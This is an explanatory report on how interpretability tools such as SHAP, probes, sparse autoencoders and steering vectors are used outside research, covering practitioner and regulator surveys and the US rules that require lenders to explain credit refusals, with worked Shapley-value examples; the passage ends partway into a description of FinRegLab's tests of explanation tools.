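# How far interpretability tools are used outside research, and what limits their use

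## What interpretability tools are and what counts as using them

Interpretability tools are methods for finding out why a machine-learning model produced a particular output. Developers create such a model by choosing a training procedure and a set of examples, rather than by writing the program line by line. The procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs fit the examples. Lenders use these models to score applicants, hospitals use them to flag suspicious scans, and AI companies build chat assistants on very large ones called language models. Some interpretability tools use only a model's inputs and outputs, while others examine the numbers in between. Lawyers and many researchers call the field "explainability" or "explainable AI".

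*Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Smith and colleagues, 2025) counted 18,254 papers with keywords on explainability or interpretability. There is much less evidence about who uses the results outside research, and that evidence is easy to misread because someone can run a tool without acting on its output.

### Opaque models, glass-box models and post-hoc explanations

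*How the machine thinks* (Burrell, 2016) distinguishes three reasons a model can be opaque: deliberate secrecy by companies or states, the technical illiteracy of the people affected, and the scale and character of machine-learning algorithms themselves. Interpretability research mostly deals with the third, which remains even for a developer with full access to the model. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers design only the training process and in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms a network has learned.

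Even a simple model can be hard to understand if it is kept secret. COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions, estimates whether a person will be arrested again. It takes in more than 130 factors, and its formula is a trade secret. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, concludes from its documentation that people could understand COMPAS if the company published it. The obstacle is a lack of disclosure, which interpretability tools cannot remedy.

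A glass-box model is one whose decision rule people can read directly. Rudin compares COMPAS with a rule list that has three conditions. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three earlier offences. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. The list and COMPAS had similar error rates on data from Broward County, Florida. Scorecards are also glass-box models. In one of Rudin's examples, a person gets one point for having at least two prior arrests and another for being 18 to 24 at release, and a total of two points corresponds to a 73.1% risk of arrest within three years. A computer chose the items and points from data, but anyone can check the sum by hand.

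A post-hoc explanation, by contrast, is produced after training, for a model that was not built to be readable. Rudin's objection begins with explanations that are themselves simpler models imitating the original. If the imitation were perfect, the original would be unnecessary. The imitation must therefore be wrong somewhere, and a user who knows that it matches the original 90% of the time still doesn't know which explanations to distrust. Even a close match in outputs is weak evidence that the two models compute them in the same way. A recidivism model might use age and criminal history but not race. Because race correlates with both in the data, an imitation based on race could reproduce many of the model's predictions, and a defendant would then read that race was the reason. Such an imitation lacks faithfulness, the researchers' term for how closely an explanation matches what the model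 actually computes.

This objection applies most directly to imitation models. Other post-hoc methods are not meant to replace the original model, and their usual fault is that they leave things out. Glass-box models are also not always available. Rudin wrote in 2018 that she had not yet found a high-stakes application that needed a black box, and her case is strongest for tables with meaningful columns, such as a credit file. Language models are different. In *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (2026), Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, including Rudin, still prefer glass-box models where they are feasible, but accept that nobody knows how to build many modern models that way. For those models, post-hoc methods are often the only option.

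### The main families of tools and the access they need

What a person can do with a model depends on how much access they have to it. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes levels of access using terms from software testing. With black-box access, a user can only send inputs and see outputs. White-box access adds the weights, the activations (the numbers a network computes internally while processing an input) and the gradients, which measure how much the output would change if one of those numbers, or an input, changed slightly. It also allows the user to train the model further. Grey-box access is anything partial, such as access to the activations but not the weights. According to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), activations and gradients make a model easier to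 reverse-engineer, which gives companies a security reason to withhold them.

Feature attribution gives each input a number for how much it contributed to one prediction. In a credit score, for example, a short employment history might subtract points and a clean repayment record might add them. The best-known version is the Shapley value, which averages an input's effect over every order in which the inputs could be revealed. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, adapted it to machine learning under the name SHAP. The numbers always compare the case with a reference population, so the same applicant can get different values when compared with all applicants than when compared with only approved ones. Kernel SHAP, the general-purpose variant, needs only black-box access to the model and data for the reference population. Tree SHAP, which *Robustness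 and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) describes as specific to models made of decision trees, needs access to the trees themselves.

Saliency maps are feature attributions for images. They highlight the pixels that are supposed to have mattered, usually by measuring how sensitive the output is to each one. This calculation uses gradients, so it requires white-box access to the model. A map shows where the model was sensitive but not what it did with that part of the picture. For example, Rudin shows two maps for one photograph of a dog, one giving the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other for "transverse flute", and they look nearly identical.

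A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the result. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) popularised the example of a lender who refuses an applicant with an income of £30,000 and adds that £45,000 would have been enough. Several such statements are usually true at once, so somebody has to choose which to give. In principle, one can find the change with only black-box access, by trying altered inputs, and the applicant needs no access at all.

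The remaining families work on activations, and researchers now apply them mostly to language models. A probe is a small classifier trained to read one property from the activations, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, placed simple probes at successive layers of a network and found that the classes were easier to separate in deeper layers. A probe needs labelled examples and read access to activations, which is a form of grey-box access. A probe's success shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it.

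Researchers can train a sparse autoencoder, or SAE, without first choosing a property to look for. An SAE is a second network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a small number of active features from a very large dictionary, in the hope that each feature will have a meaning a person can name. People or other language models then name each feature by examining the texts that activate it most strongly. Training an SAE requires activations from a large body of text. Researchers have published trained SAEs for some open-weight models, which are models whose weights anyone can download.

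Steering vectors change a model's behaviour while it runs, without changing its weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a common method, which is to average the activations over examples of a wanted behaviour, do the same for an unwanted one, and subtract the second average from the first. Adding the difference to the model's activations strengthens the wanted behaviour, and subtracting it weakens it. Steering therefore requires the ability to change activations as well as read them. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) is an early demonstration. Steering counts as an interpretability tool because it tests an interpretation: if a direction represents refusing requests, adding it should produce more refusals. Barez and colleagues caution that a successful test shows causal influence but does not explain the mechanism,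 because steering may work through several pathways at once.

### Routine use and consequential use

An interpretability tool is in routine use if it runs as a standing part of a workflow, whether or not anyone acts on its output. Suppose a bank uses a model to score loan applications. The bank's own policy requires its software to compute Shapley values for the day's decisions every night and write them to a database. This is routine use even if nobody has opened the database in two years.

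Now imagine a second bank with the same software and an analyst who does look. One input, the number of months at the current address, is lowering nearly every score from one region. The analyst traces this to a change of computer system that put a zero wherever the figure was missing, and the bank withdraws the model. This is consequential use, meaning that the tool's output changed a decision. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) uses much the same test. It defines an action as a human decision, made in response to an interpretability finding, "that would not have been taken otherwise". It also requires the action to serve some purpose outside interpretability research, so a finding that leads only to another paper on the same method does not qualify.

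The word "otherwise" makes the test demanding. If the second bank had already decided to retire its model because of loan losses, the Shapley values did not change the decision and their use was not consequential. Use can also be consequential when a bank keeps a model, if it would have scrapped the model without the reassurance. Consequential use is not always good use, since a bank may drop a sound model because of an unfaithful explanation.

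A tool may change a decision even though an easier method would have done the same job. In the invented case, counting the zeros in the address column would have exposed the fault without any Shapley values. A method that does the same job with less effort is called a simpler baseline. For language models, the usual baselines are prompting (telling the model what to do), further training, and reading the outputs. Orgad and colleagues complain that researchers too often compare interpretability methods only with one another.

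Routine use of a tool is not always consequential. Moshkovitz and colleagues believe that explanations are often generated and then discarded. Use can also be consequential without being routine, as when an engineer trains a probe to investigate a single incident and changes the model as a result. For each family of tools, the questions are therefore whether anyone runs it routinely, whether its output has changed decisions, and, where either answer is no, what prevents it.

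### Evidence of adoption and its biases

In surveys, practitioners report what they use and whether it helped. Respondents choose whether to take part, and people who found a tool useful are more likely to answer. Moshkovitz and colleagues acknowledge this about their own survey of 34 researchers and practitioners, all of whom had already worked with explainability methods. They also cite earlier work in which data scientists were enthusiastic about explanations they had misunderstood. A survey can therefore give a fair idea of which tools are popular among users, but it is a poor guide to what share of all model builders use such tools, and an even worse guide to whether using them changed a decision.

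Company case reports go into more detail, often naming the system and the fault that a tool uncovered. But companies publish their successes, so readers learn about the one bug an attribution method caught and not the months in which it caught nothing. The reports also seldom compare the tool with a simpler baseline. They can establish that consequential use has happened at least once, but not how often.

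AI developers release system cards with new models to describe how they tested them. Each card is dated and tied to a particular model, which makes it better evidence than a general claim that a company uses interpretability. Orgad and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2025 card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an example of a developer analysing activations during a safety audit. But developers run the tests themselves and choose what to report. Casper and colleagues observed in 2024 that developers did most evaluations of proprietary models in-house and disclosed methods and results selectively.

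Regulators can demand files that no outsider would otherwise see, and they have no product to advertise. But their findings cover only supervised industries, banking far more than software, and inspectors tend to write up deficiencies. Inspectors also check whether a required explanation exists and meets the rule, which is closer to evidence of routine use than of consequential use.

Controlled experiments come closest to showing whether people would have decided otherwise without an explanation. Researchers give some participants a model's explanation, withhold it from others and compare the decisions. But the participants may be volunteers working on a simplified task with nothing at stake, and a positive result shows what an explanation could do without showing that any hospital or bank has adopted it. Experiments with people are also scarce. Of the 18,254 papers that Suh and colleagues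 found, 253 contained terms suggesting that people had taken part in evaluating a method, and 128, or 0.7% of the total, reported some form of human study.

Moshkovitz and colleagues reported that a higher share of papers, 11%, included user studies. They had a language model answer fixed questions about 617 papers from three leading machine-learning conferences, and 77% of those papers proposed a new method. The two percentages don't really conflict, because Suh and colleagues searched by keyword across a far wider literature, including papers that mention explainability only in passing, while the 617 papers had been filtered to those mainly about it. The higher figure also relies on what the papers claim, as read by a language model that agreed with human readers on 88% of a small sample. Moshkovitz and colleagues also left out venues for research on human-computer interaction, where they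 say user studies are more common. By either figure, most proposed tools have never been tested with users.

All of these sources miss use that nobody reports. A bank has no reason to announce that an attribution method exposed an embarrassing error, and an AI company may treat its monitoring methods as a security matter. The gap between actual and reported use is probably widest for tools that work on activations, because only the developer of a proprietary model and a few invited outsiders can run them on it. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) describes the users of interfaces built on some activation-reading techniques as mainly expert safety auditors, a small group whose work often stays inside the company. So the lack of a published case is weaker evidence against the use of probes or steering vectors than against the use of counterfactual explanations, which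 a lender would have to show to its customers.

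## What surveys of practitioners show

Much of the early evidence on who uses interpretability tools at work comes from two sets of interviews published in 2020. For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues interviewed about 50 people in roughly 30 organisations. The organisations that used explanations did so mostly to help their own machine-learning engineers debug models. Few explanations reached the people affected by the models' decisions. Bhatt and colleagues saw a gap between this practice and the usual public argument for the tools, which is that they make automated decisions transparent to outsiders.

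The audience affects how good an explanation has to be. An engineer who reads that a model relies heavily on postcodes can remove them, retrain the model and see what happens, but a rejected applicant has no way to check the explanation. A method that is wrong one time in five may therefore still be useful to the engineer, even though it misleads a fifth of the applicants.

Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020), in *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, interviewed 22 people who worked with models in industry. They describe interpretability as often a joint effort, in which colleagues in different roles compare their ideas of how a model works, partly to build trust in each other as well as in the model. These conversations can lead a team to change a model without using any specialised tool. But interviews with 22 or 50 people can't establish how common any of this is. The best source for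 that is a series of surveys by British regulators.

### Financial firms in Britain

The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulate Britain's banks, insurers and investment firms, have surveyed the industry about AI four times since 2019. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports the results of the third survey, which 118 firms answered, including 50 UK banks, 19 insurers and 18 international banks. Three quarters of the firms were already using AI, and 81% of those, or roughly 72 firms, used some kind of explainability method. The most common methods were feature importance (72%) and Shapley values (64%). More than half of the firms used three or more methods.

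The Bank uses "feature importance" to mean a general ranking of a model's inputs. A lender might learn from such a ranking that income matters more than the age of an account across all its applicants. The two methods overlap, because averaging the size of the Shapley values over many applicants also produces a ranking. A firm can therefore report both after running one piece of software.

The types of model in use help to account for these high figures. Gradient boosting made up 32% of all the AI uses that firms reported, by far the largest share, while transformers, the type of network behind language models, made up only 10%. A gradient-boosting model adds together the outputs of many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors that the earlier trees left. The inputs are usually named columns in a table, so people can understand what a number attached to "months since last missed payment"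 refers to. Shapley values can also be calculated quickly for these models. In principle, a Shapley value depends on the model's output for every combination of inputs, about a million for 20 columns, but Tree SHAP uses the structure of the trees to avoid working through them one by one.

Among firms using AI or planning to, 46% reported only a "partial understanding" of the technologies they used, while 34% reported a complete one. The Bank of England attributes this largely to models from outside suppliers, which accounted for a third of all uses and for 64% of those in risk and compliance. A firm may know little about a fraud model it bought, even if it can run Shapley values on a credit model it built. Feature attribution could show which inputs moved the bought model's score, but not what data the supplier used for training or whether the supplier recently changed the model.

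The same firms named "appropriate transparency and explainability" as one of the three largest non-regulatory constraints on their use of AI. In all, 79% of firms called it a constraint: 16% a large one, 38% a medium one and 25% a small one. With percentages this high, most of the firms that had an explainability method must still have considered explainability a constraint.

### The 2026 survey and the move to bought-in models

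The regulators published a fourth survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), on 26 October. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 firms responded and 105 of them completed the full questionnaire. The share using AI had risen to 86%. The regulators cautioned that the respondents and the scope of the questions had changed since 2024, which limits direct comparison.

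Even with that caution, the mix of models looks very different from 2024. Generative AI, which produces text, images or code, made up 56% of the AI systems that firms reported. The closest 2024 figure is the 17% of uses that relied on foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which most generative AI runs. The definitions don't match exactly, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference. The 81% figure for explainability methods dates from when gradient boosting was the industry's leading type of model, so it shouldn't be applied to the chat assistants and coding tools that firms have added since.

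Firms also buy more of their AI. Wraight (2026), in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, reports that outside suppliers provided 39% of all systems and 53% of those that firms rated as highly material, meaning that they matter most to the business and its customers. In 2024 suppliers had provided 35% of the highly material systems. Some 77% of respondents reported deep knowledge of the AI they had developed themselves, but only 24% did so for AI from third parties. For the bought systems, 81% relied on the supplier's assurances and on contracts. (This figure has nothing to do with the 81% of firms that used an explainability method in 2024.)

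A supplier's assurance, like an explanation, gives a firm a reason to rely on a model that its staff can't inspect. It also takes much less work, because the firm signs a contract and files the supplier's documents, and nobody has to obtain access to the model or judge whether an attribution is right. Still, respondents did not seem comfortable with the arrangement. Wraight adds that 34% named limited transparency as a major constraint on adopting third-party AI, and that 54% had difficulty applying their usual model risk procedures to suppliers' models.

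EconoTimes' *63% of Bank Executives Would Trade AI Transparency for Performance* reports on a survey of 300 banking executives in 31 countries, which the research company FT Longitude conducted in June and July 2026. SAS and Microsoft, which both sell AI products to banks, sponsored the research. In the survey, 63% of executives said they would consider less transparent AI in return for better performance, which measures their willingness rather than what their banks have bought. 10% said that their banks already let AI make autonomous credit or risk decisions at scale, and 18% said that they had fully operational, embedded processes for governing AI models.

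### People who work with explanation methods

Firms answer the regulators' surveys as institutions. Researchers have also questioned individual users of explanation methods, whose answers give a better idea of what the work is like.

*Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (Dhaini, Müller and colleagues, 2025) covers software that handles text. The researchers contacted 94 experts and interviewed 15 between December 2023 and September 2024. The list of participants shows ten from industry and the rest from academia, although the discussion of limitations gives nine from industry. The interviewees' projects included matching CVs to jobs, detecting hate speech and deciding insurance claims.

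All 15 interviewees used methods that alter the input and track how the output changes. Eight mentioned SHAP and seven mentioned LIME, which fits a small, readable model to the larger model's behaviour around a single case. For a text, both methods remove or mask words and run the model again. If the score for "hate speech" drops sharply whenever one word is missing, that word receives a large attribution. Six also used gradient-based methods.

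Most of them were unhappy with the results. Only four said that the methods were sufficient for their purposes, and 11 said that they were not. Dhaini and colleagues collected a long list of complaints:

- Explanations took too much computing power and memory, and often arrived too late for a system that had to respond in real time.
- Interviewees had no agreed way to judge whether an explanation was good, and seldom had human-written explanations to compare it with.
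- Some of the software libraries had gone without maintenance.
- An explanation that made sense to an engineer could mean nothing to a client, and an engineer without medical training could not make sense of an explanation of a model's decision on a medical text.
- Companies struggled to work out what new rules such as the EU's AI Act required of them.

The methods these interviewees relied on also become impractical for very large language models, partly because they require another run of the model for every altered version of a text. Another reason is that it is less clear what an attribution would mean for several paragraphs written by a chat assistant than for a classifier's single score. Interviewees complained that existing software covered only a fixed set of classification tasks and asked for versions that could handle text generation.

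Explanation was a main requirement in seven interviewees' projects and an additional feature in five. The other three said their projects had not considered it. The most common motive was to justify a model's output to someone else. A data scientist at an AI consultancy said that some clients feared models whose outputs came without explanations, and that explanations served "to remove the blockage of the AI implementations". Explanations therefore affected business decisions, since these clients might otherwise have refused the models. But an explanation can reassure a client whether or not it is faithful, so these sales are not evidence that the tools work.

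Moshkovitz and colleagues asked 43 respondents to describe a recent project. Their main results exclude nine who had used only glass-box models. Of the remaining 34, 24 were academics and only six worked in industry. Each person accounts for almost three percentage points, so the reported percentages are less precise than they look.

Feature attribution was again the most widely used family of methods, with 70.6% of respondents using it. Those 24 people named 16 different techniques. Asked why they had chosen theirs, 52.9% of respondents said it was easy to implement or well documented, 47.1% said it was popular, and only 29.4% said rigorous research and testing supported it. Someone who has a week to explain a model will naturally start with a package that is easy to install, so a more faithful method with poor documentation may never be tried.

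Checking the explanations was harder. 44.1% of respondents did not know how to check an explanation's quality, and the same share found it difficult to understand the results or explain them to end users. The most common check, also at 44.1%, was to compare the explanation with what experts already believed. This can catch an absurd explanation, but it also favours explanations that repeat the experts' assumptions. If a hospital model has learned to rely on which scanner took an image, an unfaithful explanation that highlights the lung will look more plausible to a radiologist than a faithful one. Another 14.7% had made no check and assumed their explanations were correct because they matched expectations, while 8.8% had made no check and were not sure.

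Even so, most of the 34 respondents thought that the methods had helped. 44.1% said they had helped significantly and 32.4% said moderately, while only one person said they had not helped at all. But 15 respondents did not know how to check an explanation, and they must include at least seven of the 26 who reported significant or moderate help. Those seven may have been right that the methods helped, since an explanation can suggest a useful experiment even if nobody has verified it. But their satisfaction isn't evidence that the explanations were correct.

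The nine people who had used only glass-box models were happier. Seven said the models had helped significantly, and two said moderately. They didn't have to check whether a separate explanation matched the model, because a glass-box model can be read directly. Nine people are too few for a firm comparison, and people who choose glass-box models may have easier problems, such as those involving small tables with meaningful columns.

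Three of the 34 respondents (8.8%) named compliance with regulations as a goal. The most common goals were understanding patterns in data and enhancing trust, at 58.8% each, followed by debugging and improving a model, at 52.9%. The survey is weak evidence of how much regulation matters to the use of these tools, because its sample, with 24 academics and six people from industry, includes few who would ever have to satisfy a bank supervisor.

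### Why widespread use and little influence can both be true

Moshkovitz and colleagues also write that explanations rarely influence real workflows. This is mostly compatible with two survey figures that seem to contradict it, because those figures measure adoption and perceived helpfulness rather than influence on workflows. Of the financial firms that use AI, 81% employ an explainability method, and 76.5% of Moshkovitz and colleagues' own respondents found the methods at least moderately helpful.

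The 81% is the share of firms that employ an explainability method, and a firm can use many AI systems. In 2024 the median firm had nine uses of AI, and the median large international bank had 49. A bank that computes Shapley values for one credit model and nothing else still counts as employing a method. If every firm with a method applied it to one use in nine, the figure would still be 81%, but about 89% of the industry's AI would be unexplained. This is an extreme case, and the true share of AI that is explained could be far higher. It is hard to estimate because some firms have many more systems than others. In the 2026 survey, as Wraight reports, almost half of the firms had ten or fewer AI systems, while the ten firms with the most had 43% of all systems between them. Whether those ten firms explain their systems has little effect on a percentage of firms, even though they run nearly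 half the systems in the survey.

The type of model also matters. The financial firms in 2024 worked largely with tabular data and decision trees, for which feature attribution is quick and its output is easy to interpret. Many of the criticisms concern image and language models, for which attribution is slower and its output is harder to interpret. A critic who mostly sees attempts to explain language models and a risk manager who mostly sees credit scores could therefore disagree about whether the tools are useful, even if both describe their own experience accurately.

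Routine use is also different from consequential use. The Bank of England counted firms on the basis of routine use, while Moshkovitz and colleagues are concerned with consequential use. Their question about whether a method "helped" comes closer to measuring this, but a respondent who wanted to understand a dataset or increase trust could truthfully say yes without having changed any decision.

How rare the influence of explanations seems also depends on the denominator. Suppose a lender explains each of 100,000 decisions a year, and the explanations lead it to withdraw one faulty model. Nearly all of the explanations changed nothing, but running the explanation method may still have been worthwhile.

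The survey of 34 people did not measure how much explanations influence decisions. Moshkovitz and colleagues base their claim that the influence is small mainly on earlier work, including the 2020 interviews by Bhatt and colleagues. They also write that 38.2% of respondents could not integrate explanations into their workflows, but those 13 people had ticked only that they had "encountered challenges" in doing so, and people often overcome such challenges. The survey gives good grounds for thinking that explanation methods are awkward to use and hard to check, but it provides much less evidence about how often they change a decision.

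Self-selection affects all these studies, though not always in the same direction. Dhaini and colleagues looked for people with experience of explaining or interpreting language software, so their sample, like that of Moshkovitz and colleagues, leaves out people who never tried the tools. Most of the interviewees were still dissatisfied, which makes their complaints more credible. The regulators' surveys do include firms without any explainability method, so only they can provide an adoption rate. However, a firm answering its own regulator has some reason to present its controls favorably, and the question about explainability methods is easy to answer yes to.

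The surveys show with some confidence that by 2024 most British financial firms that used AI ran feature attribution somewhere, as ordinary practice rather than an experiment. They don't support a similar claim for language models, and they don't show how often the output mattered in any setting.

### What the surveys leave unmeasured

None of these surveys measures how many deployed models come with explanations, how often people look at those explanations, or what a team would have done without them. Respondents would struggle to answer the last question from memory, but a survey could get closer by asking for the most recent decision that an explanation changed and what evidence the team had at the time. An engineer who could name the model, the fault and the date would be more convincing than one who ticked "helped significantly". The answers would also show whether a simpler baseline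 had already pointed to the same fault.

The respondents are also nearly all people who build, manage or study models, and the surveys did not include the people affected by the models' decisions. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 29.4% of respondents said they had intended their explanations for non-experts, among other audiences, but nobody asked the non-experts whether they had received or understood them. Bhatt and colleagues found that explanations mostly stayed with engineers, and the newer surveys, six years later, can't show whether this has changed.

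The surveys provide little data on industries outside finance. The Bank of England found that insurers were the heaviest users of AI in 2024, with 95% already using it, but it published its explainability figures for all firms together. The evidence on health care comes mainly from a few individuals. About one in ten of the 34 people surveyed by Moshkovitz and colleagues gave medicine as their research area, and some of the people interviewed by Dhaini and colleagues had worked on medical projects. They can describe the obstacles they met, but they are too few to represent the hospitals of any country.

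The surveys are least informative about methods that work on activations. Four of the 34 respondents had used mechanistic interpretability, which studies a network's internal computations, and ten had used concept-based methods, which include sparse autoencoders. Only six respondents were from industry, so these numbers mostly reflect what academics were studying. A larger survey might not help much, because only a few companies develop the most capable language models, and a percentage of so few would mean little.

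## How lenders turn model scores into reasons for refusal

The British surveys found feature attribution common in finance. In the United States, the law makes some method of explanation unavoidable for lenders. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require a lender that refuses an application to give the applicant specific reasons, or at least explain how to get them. The same duty covers other "adverse actions", such as cutting an existing credit limit. A lender that uses a machine-learning model therefore needs an individual explanation for every refusal, and it must tell each applicant the result within 30 days of receiving a completed application. This recurring legal need makes credit the most settled use of interpretability tools.

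### What American law requires

Section 1002.9(b)(2) of Regulation B requires lenders to name the principal reasons for a refusal. A lender can't just tell applicants that they fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for the regulation, gives the details in its official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*. The reasons must accurately describe factors the lender scored, and the lender may not leave out a principal one. If the age of a car counted heavily against someone, the notice has to include "age of automobile", even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan. The commentary doesn't fix the number of reasons, but the CFPB considers more than four unlikely to help. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor hurt the applicant, so the notice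 can list "length of residence" without adding that it was too short.

Applicants learn which factors counted most against them, but not how the model combined those factors or what would have changed the result. This is less than researchers usually mean by an explanation. The law firm Skadden pointed out in *CFPB applies adverse action notification requirement* (2024) that the commentary on choosing reasons had not changed materially in more than 20 years, despite the spread of AI models.

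The CFPB tried to apply these rules to newer models in two circulars. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) states that lenders must give specific reasons even if their algorithms are too complex for them to identify those reasons accurately. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) adds that lenders may not pick from the checklist on the agency's sample forms when the listed reasons are not the real ones. The law firm Covington objected in *CFPB circular on AI credit denials at odds with existing law* (2023) that the agency had issued the second circular without public input and had created legal uncertainty instead of resolving it.

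The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its list *Withdrawn Guidance*. The law firm WBK noted in its *Federal Regulatory Developments* that the agency might later reissue some of the guidance it withdrew that month.

Lenders must still give specific and accurate reasons for refusal, because the statute and the regulation require them, but they no longer have a CFPB circular that explains what this means for complex models. The CFPB amended Regulation B in 2026, with effect from 21 July. *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, by the law firm Cooley, lists three changes: a narrower ban on discouraging applicants, new limits on special-purpose credit programmes, and the end of the "effects test", under which a neutral practice could count as discrimination because of its unequal results. None of these changes alters the duty to give reasons.

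The Federal Reserve has warned that rent and employment records used in lending decisions can serve as proxies for unfair lending practices, according to PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026). NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026) reports a complaint by the group Better Markets that AI guidance from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal bank regulator, ignores the fair-lending risks when algorithms refuse credit without clear reasons.

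From 1 January 2027, a Colorado law will require banks to disclose their use of AI, show customers all the data that the AI used to refuse them, and let them correct mistakes (Crosman, 2026, *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*). A bank can list this data without using an attribution method, so an applicant could see several hundred entries and still not know which ones mattered. A federal notice, by contrast, names a few factors but need not show the data behind them.

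### How a Shapley value is calculated

A lender that uses a complex model has to work out which inputs lowered a particular applicant's score, and by how much. The Shapley value of input *i* is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ], summed over every set S of inputs that does not contain *i*

Here *n* is the number of inputs, |S| is the number of inputs in the set S, and v(S) is the model's average output when only the inputs in S are known. To calculate v(S), the software keeps the applicant's real values for the known inputs, fills in the others with values from the reference population, and averages the model's outputs. The first bracket is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before *i*. The second bracket is the change in average output when input *i* also becomes known.

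In an invented example, a model estimates an applicant's probability of approval from two inputs, debt and payment history. The reference population is all applicants. The estimated probability is 0.60 with neither input known, 0.40 with only the applicant's debt known, 0.50 with only the payment history known, and 0.20 with both known.

Debt and payment history can be considered in either order. If debt comes first, it lowers the probability from 0.60 to 0.40, a change of −0.20. If it comes second, it lowers the probability from 0.50 to 0.20, a change of −0.30. The average, −0.25, is the Shapley value of debt. Payment history changes the probability by −0.10 if it comes first and by −0.20 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is −0.15. The two values add up to −0.40, the full change from 0.60 to 0.20. Debt accounts for more of that change, so it is the main reason for the refusal.

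### Why the reference population matters

Suppose the lender now compares the same person with approved applicants only. The model and its probability of 0.20 stay the same, but the averages for the unknown inputs now come from the approved applicants.

| | Compared with all applicants | Compared with approved applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Neither input known | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Only debt known | 0.40 | 0.60 |
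| Only payment history known | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Both known | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| **Shapley value of debt** | **−0.25** | **−0.225** |
| **Shapley value of payment history** | **−0.15** | **−0.375** |

Payment history can become the main reason for refusal when the applicant is compared with approved applicants instead of applicants in general. This could happen if, for instance, nearly all approved applicants have clean records, so this person's missed payments stand out more. Both calculations are correct, but they compare the applicant with different groups. The reasons for a refusal therefore depend on both the model and the comparison group, which someone at the lender or its software supplier has to choose.

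The CFPB's commentary largely lets lenders choose how to identify the reasons for a refusal. With a credit-scoring system, a lender can pick the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average, either for applicants at or slightly above the pass mark or for all applicants. Lenders can also use any other method whose results are substantially similar to those of either one.

For a simple scorecard, these methods give exactly the Shapley values. Each factor adds the same number of points whatever the other factors are, so the order in which factors are added doesn't matter. A factor's Shapley value is the applicant's points for that factor minus the average in the reference population. The commentary thus allows two reference populations, which can produce different reasons for the same refusal.

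Neither of the two is the group of all approved applicants, which I used in the example's second column.

Many approved applicants score far above the pass mark, so comparing a refused applicant with all of them shows how that person differs from a typical good customer. Comparing the applicant with people who only just passed comes closer to showing why they were refused.

### From the attribution to the letter

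An attribution is only part of what a lender needs. Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, describe two tasks: identifying what drove the model's prediction for one applicant, and translating it into the "reason codes" that appear on the notice. In practice the work runs roughly as follows:

1. The model scores the application, and the lender compares the score with its threshold.
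2. If the score fails, software calculates how much each input contributed, relative to the chosen reference population.
3. The software discards inputs that helped the applicant and ranks the rest.
4. It combines closely related inputs into groups.
5. A table that the lender drew up in advance links each input or group to a reason code.
6. The top codes, usually no more than four, go into the letter.

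Grouping related inputs can change the order of the reasons. For example, a model might have separate inputs for payments 30, 60 and 90 days late, each with a Shapley value of −0.06, and an input for debt with a value of −0.10. If the inputs are ranked separately, debt comes first. But Shapley values can be added, so a single "late payments" group has a value of −0.18 and moves ahead of debt.

Lenders also use judgement when they choose codes. Blattner and colleagues report that lenders often use the sample reasons in Regulation B or similarly broad categories, partly to reduce legal uncertainty and to avoid revealing how they assess applicants. Broad categories can also be easier to understand than the names of individual inputs. But a lender can leave out a lot of information when it reduces hundreds or thousands of inputs to four phrases.

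Some refusals come from a fixed rule or a human reviewer rather than the model. A lender may automatically reject anyone with a recent bankruptcy, in which case the CFPB's commentary requires the notice to give that specific factor. If an application passes the model but fails a human review, the reasons must come from the review. In both cases, a Shapley value would be the wrong explanation, even if it accurately described the model's score.

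### FinRegLab's tests of explanation tools

Blattner and colleagues, working with the non-profit research organisation FinRegLab, tested whether the tools find the right inputs. Their funders included JPMorgan Chase and Mastercard's Center for Inclusive Growth. They used real credit-bureau records from 2009 to 2017, with 652 inputs per person, to build several models that predict default. The simpler ones, including a logistic regression (a weighted sum of inputs converted into a probability), used 44 inputs. The complex ones were a gradient-boosting model and a larger neural network.

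The researchers then selected 3,000 credit-card applicants whose default risk was above 10% according to the gradient-boosting model, and treated them as refused. Five companies that sell explanation tools named four inputs behind each refusal, and the researchers ran four open-source tools themselves. Nobody knew the true reasons, so the study relied on two indirect tests.

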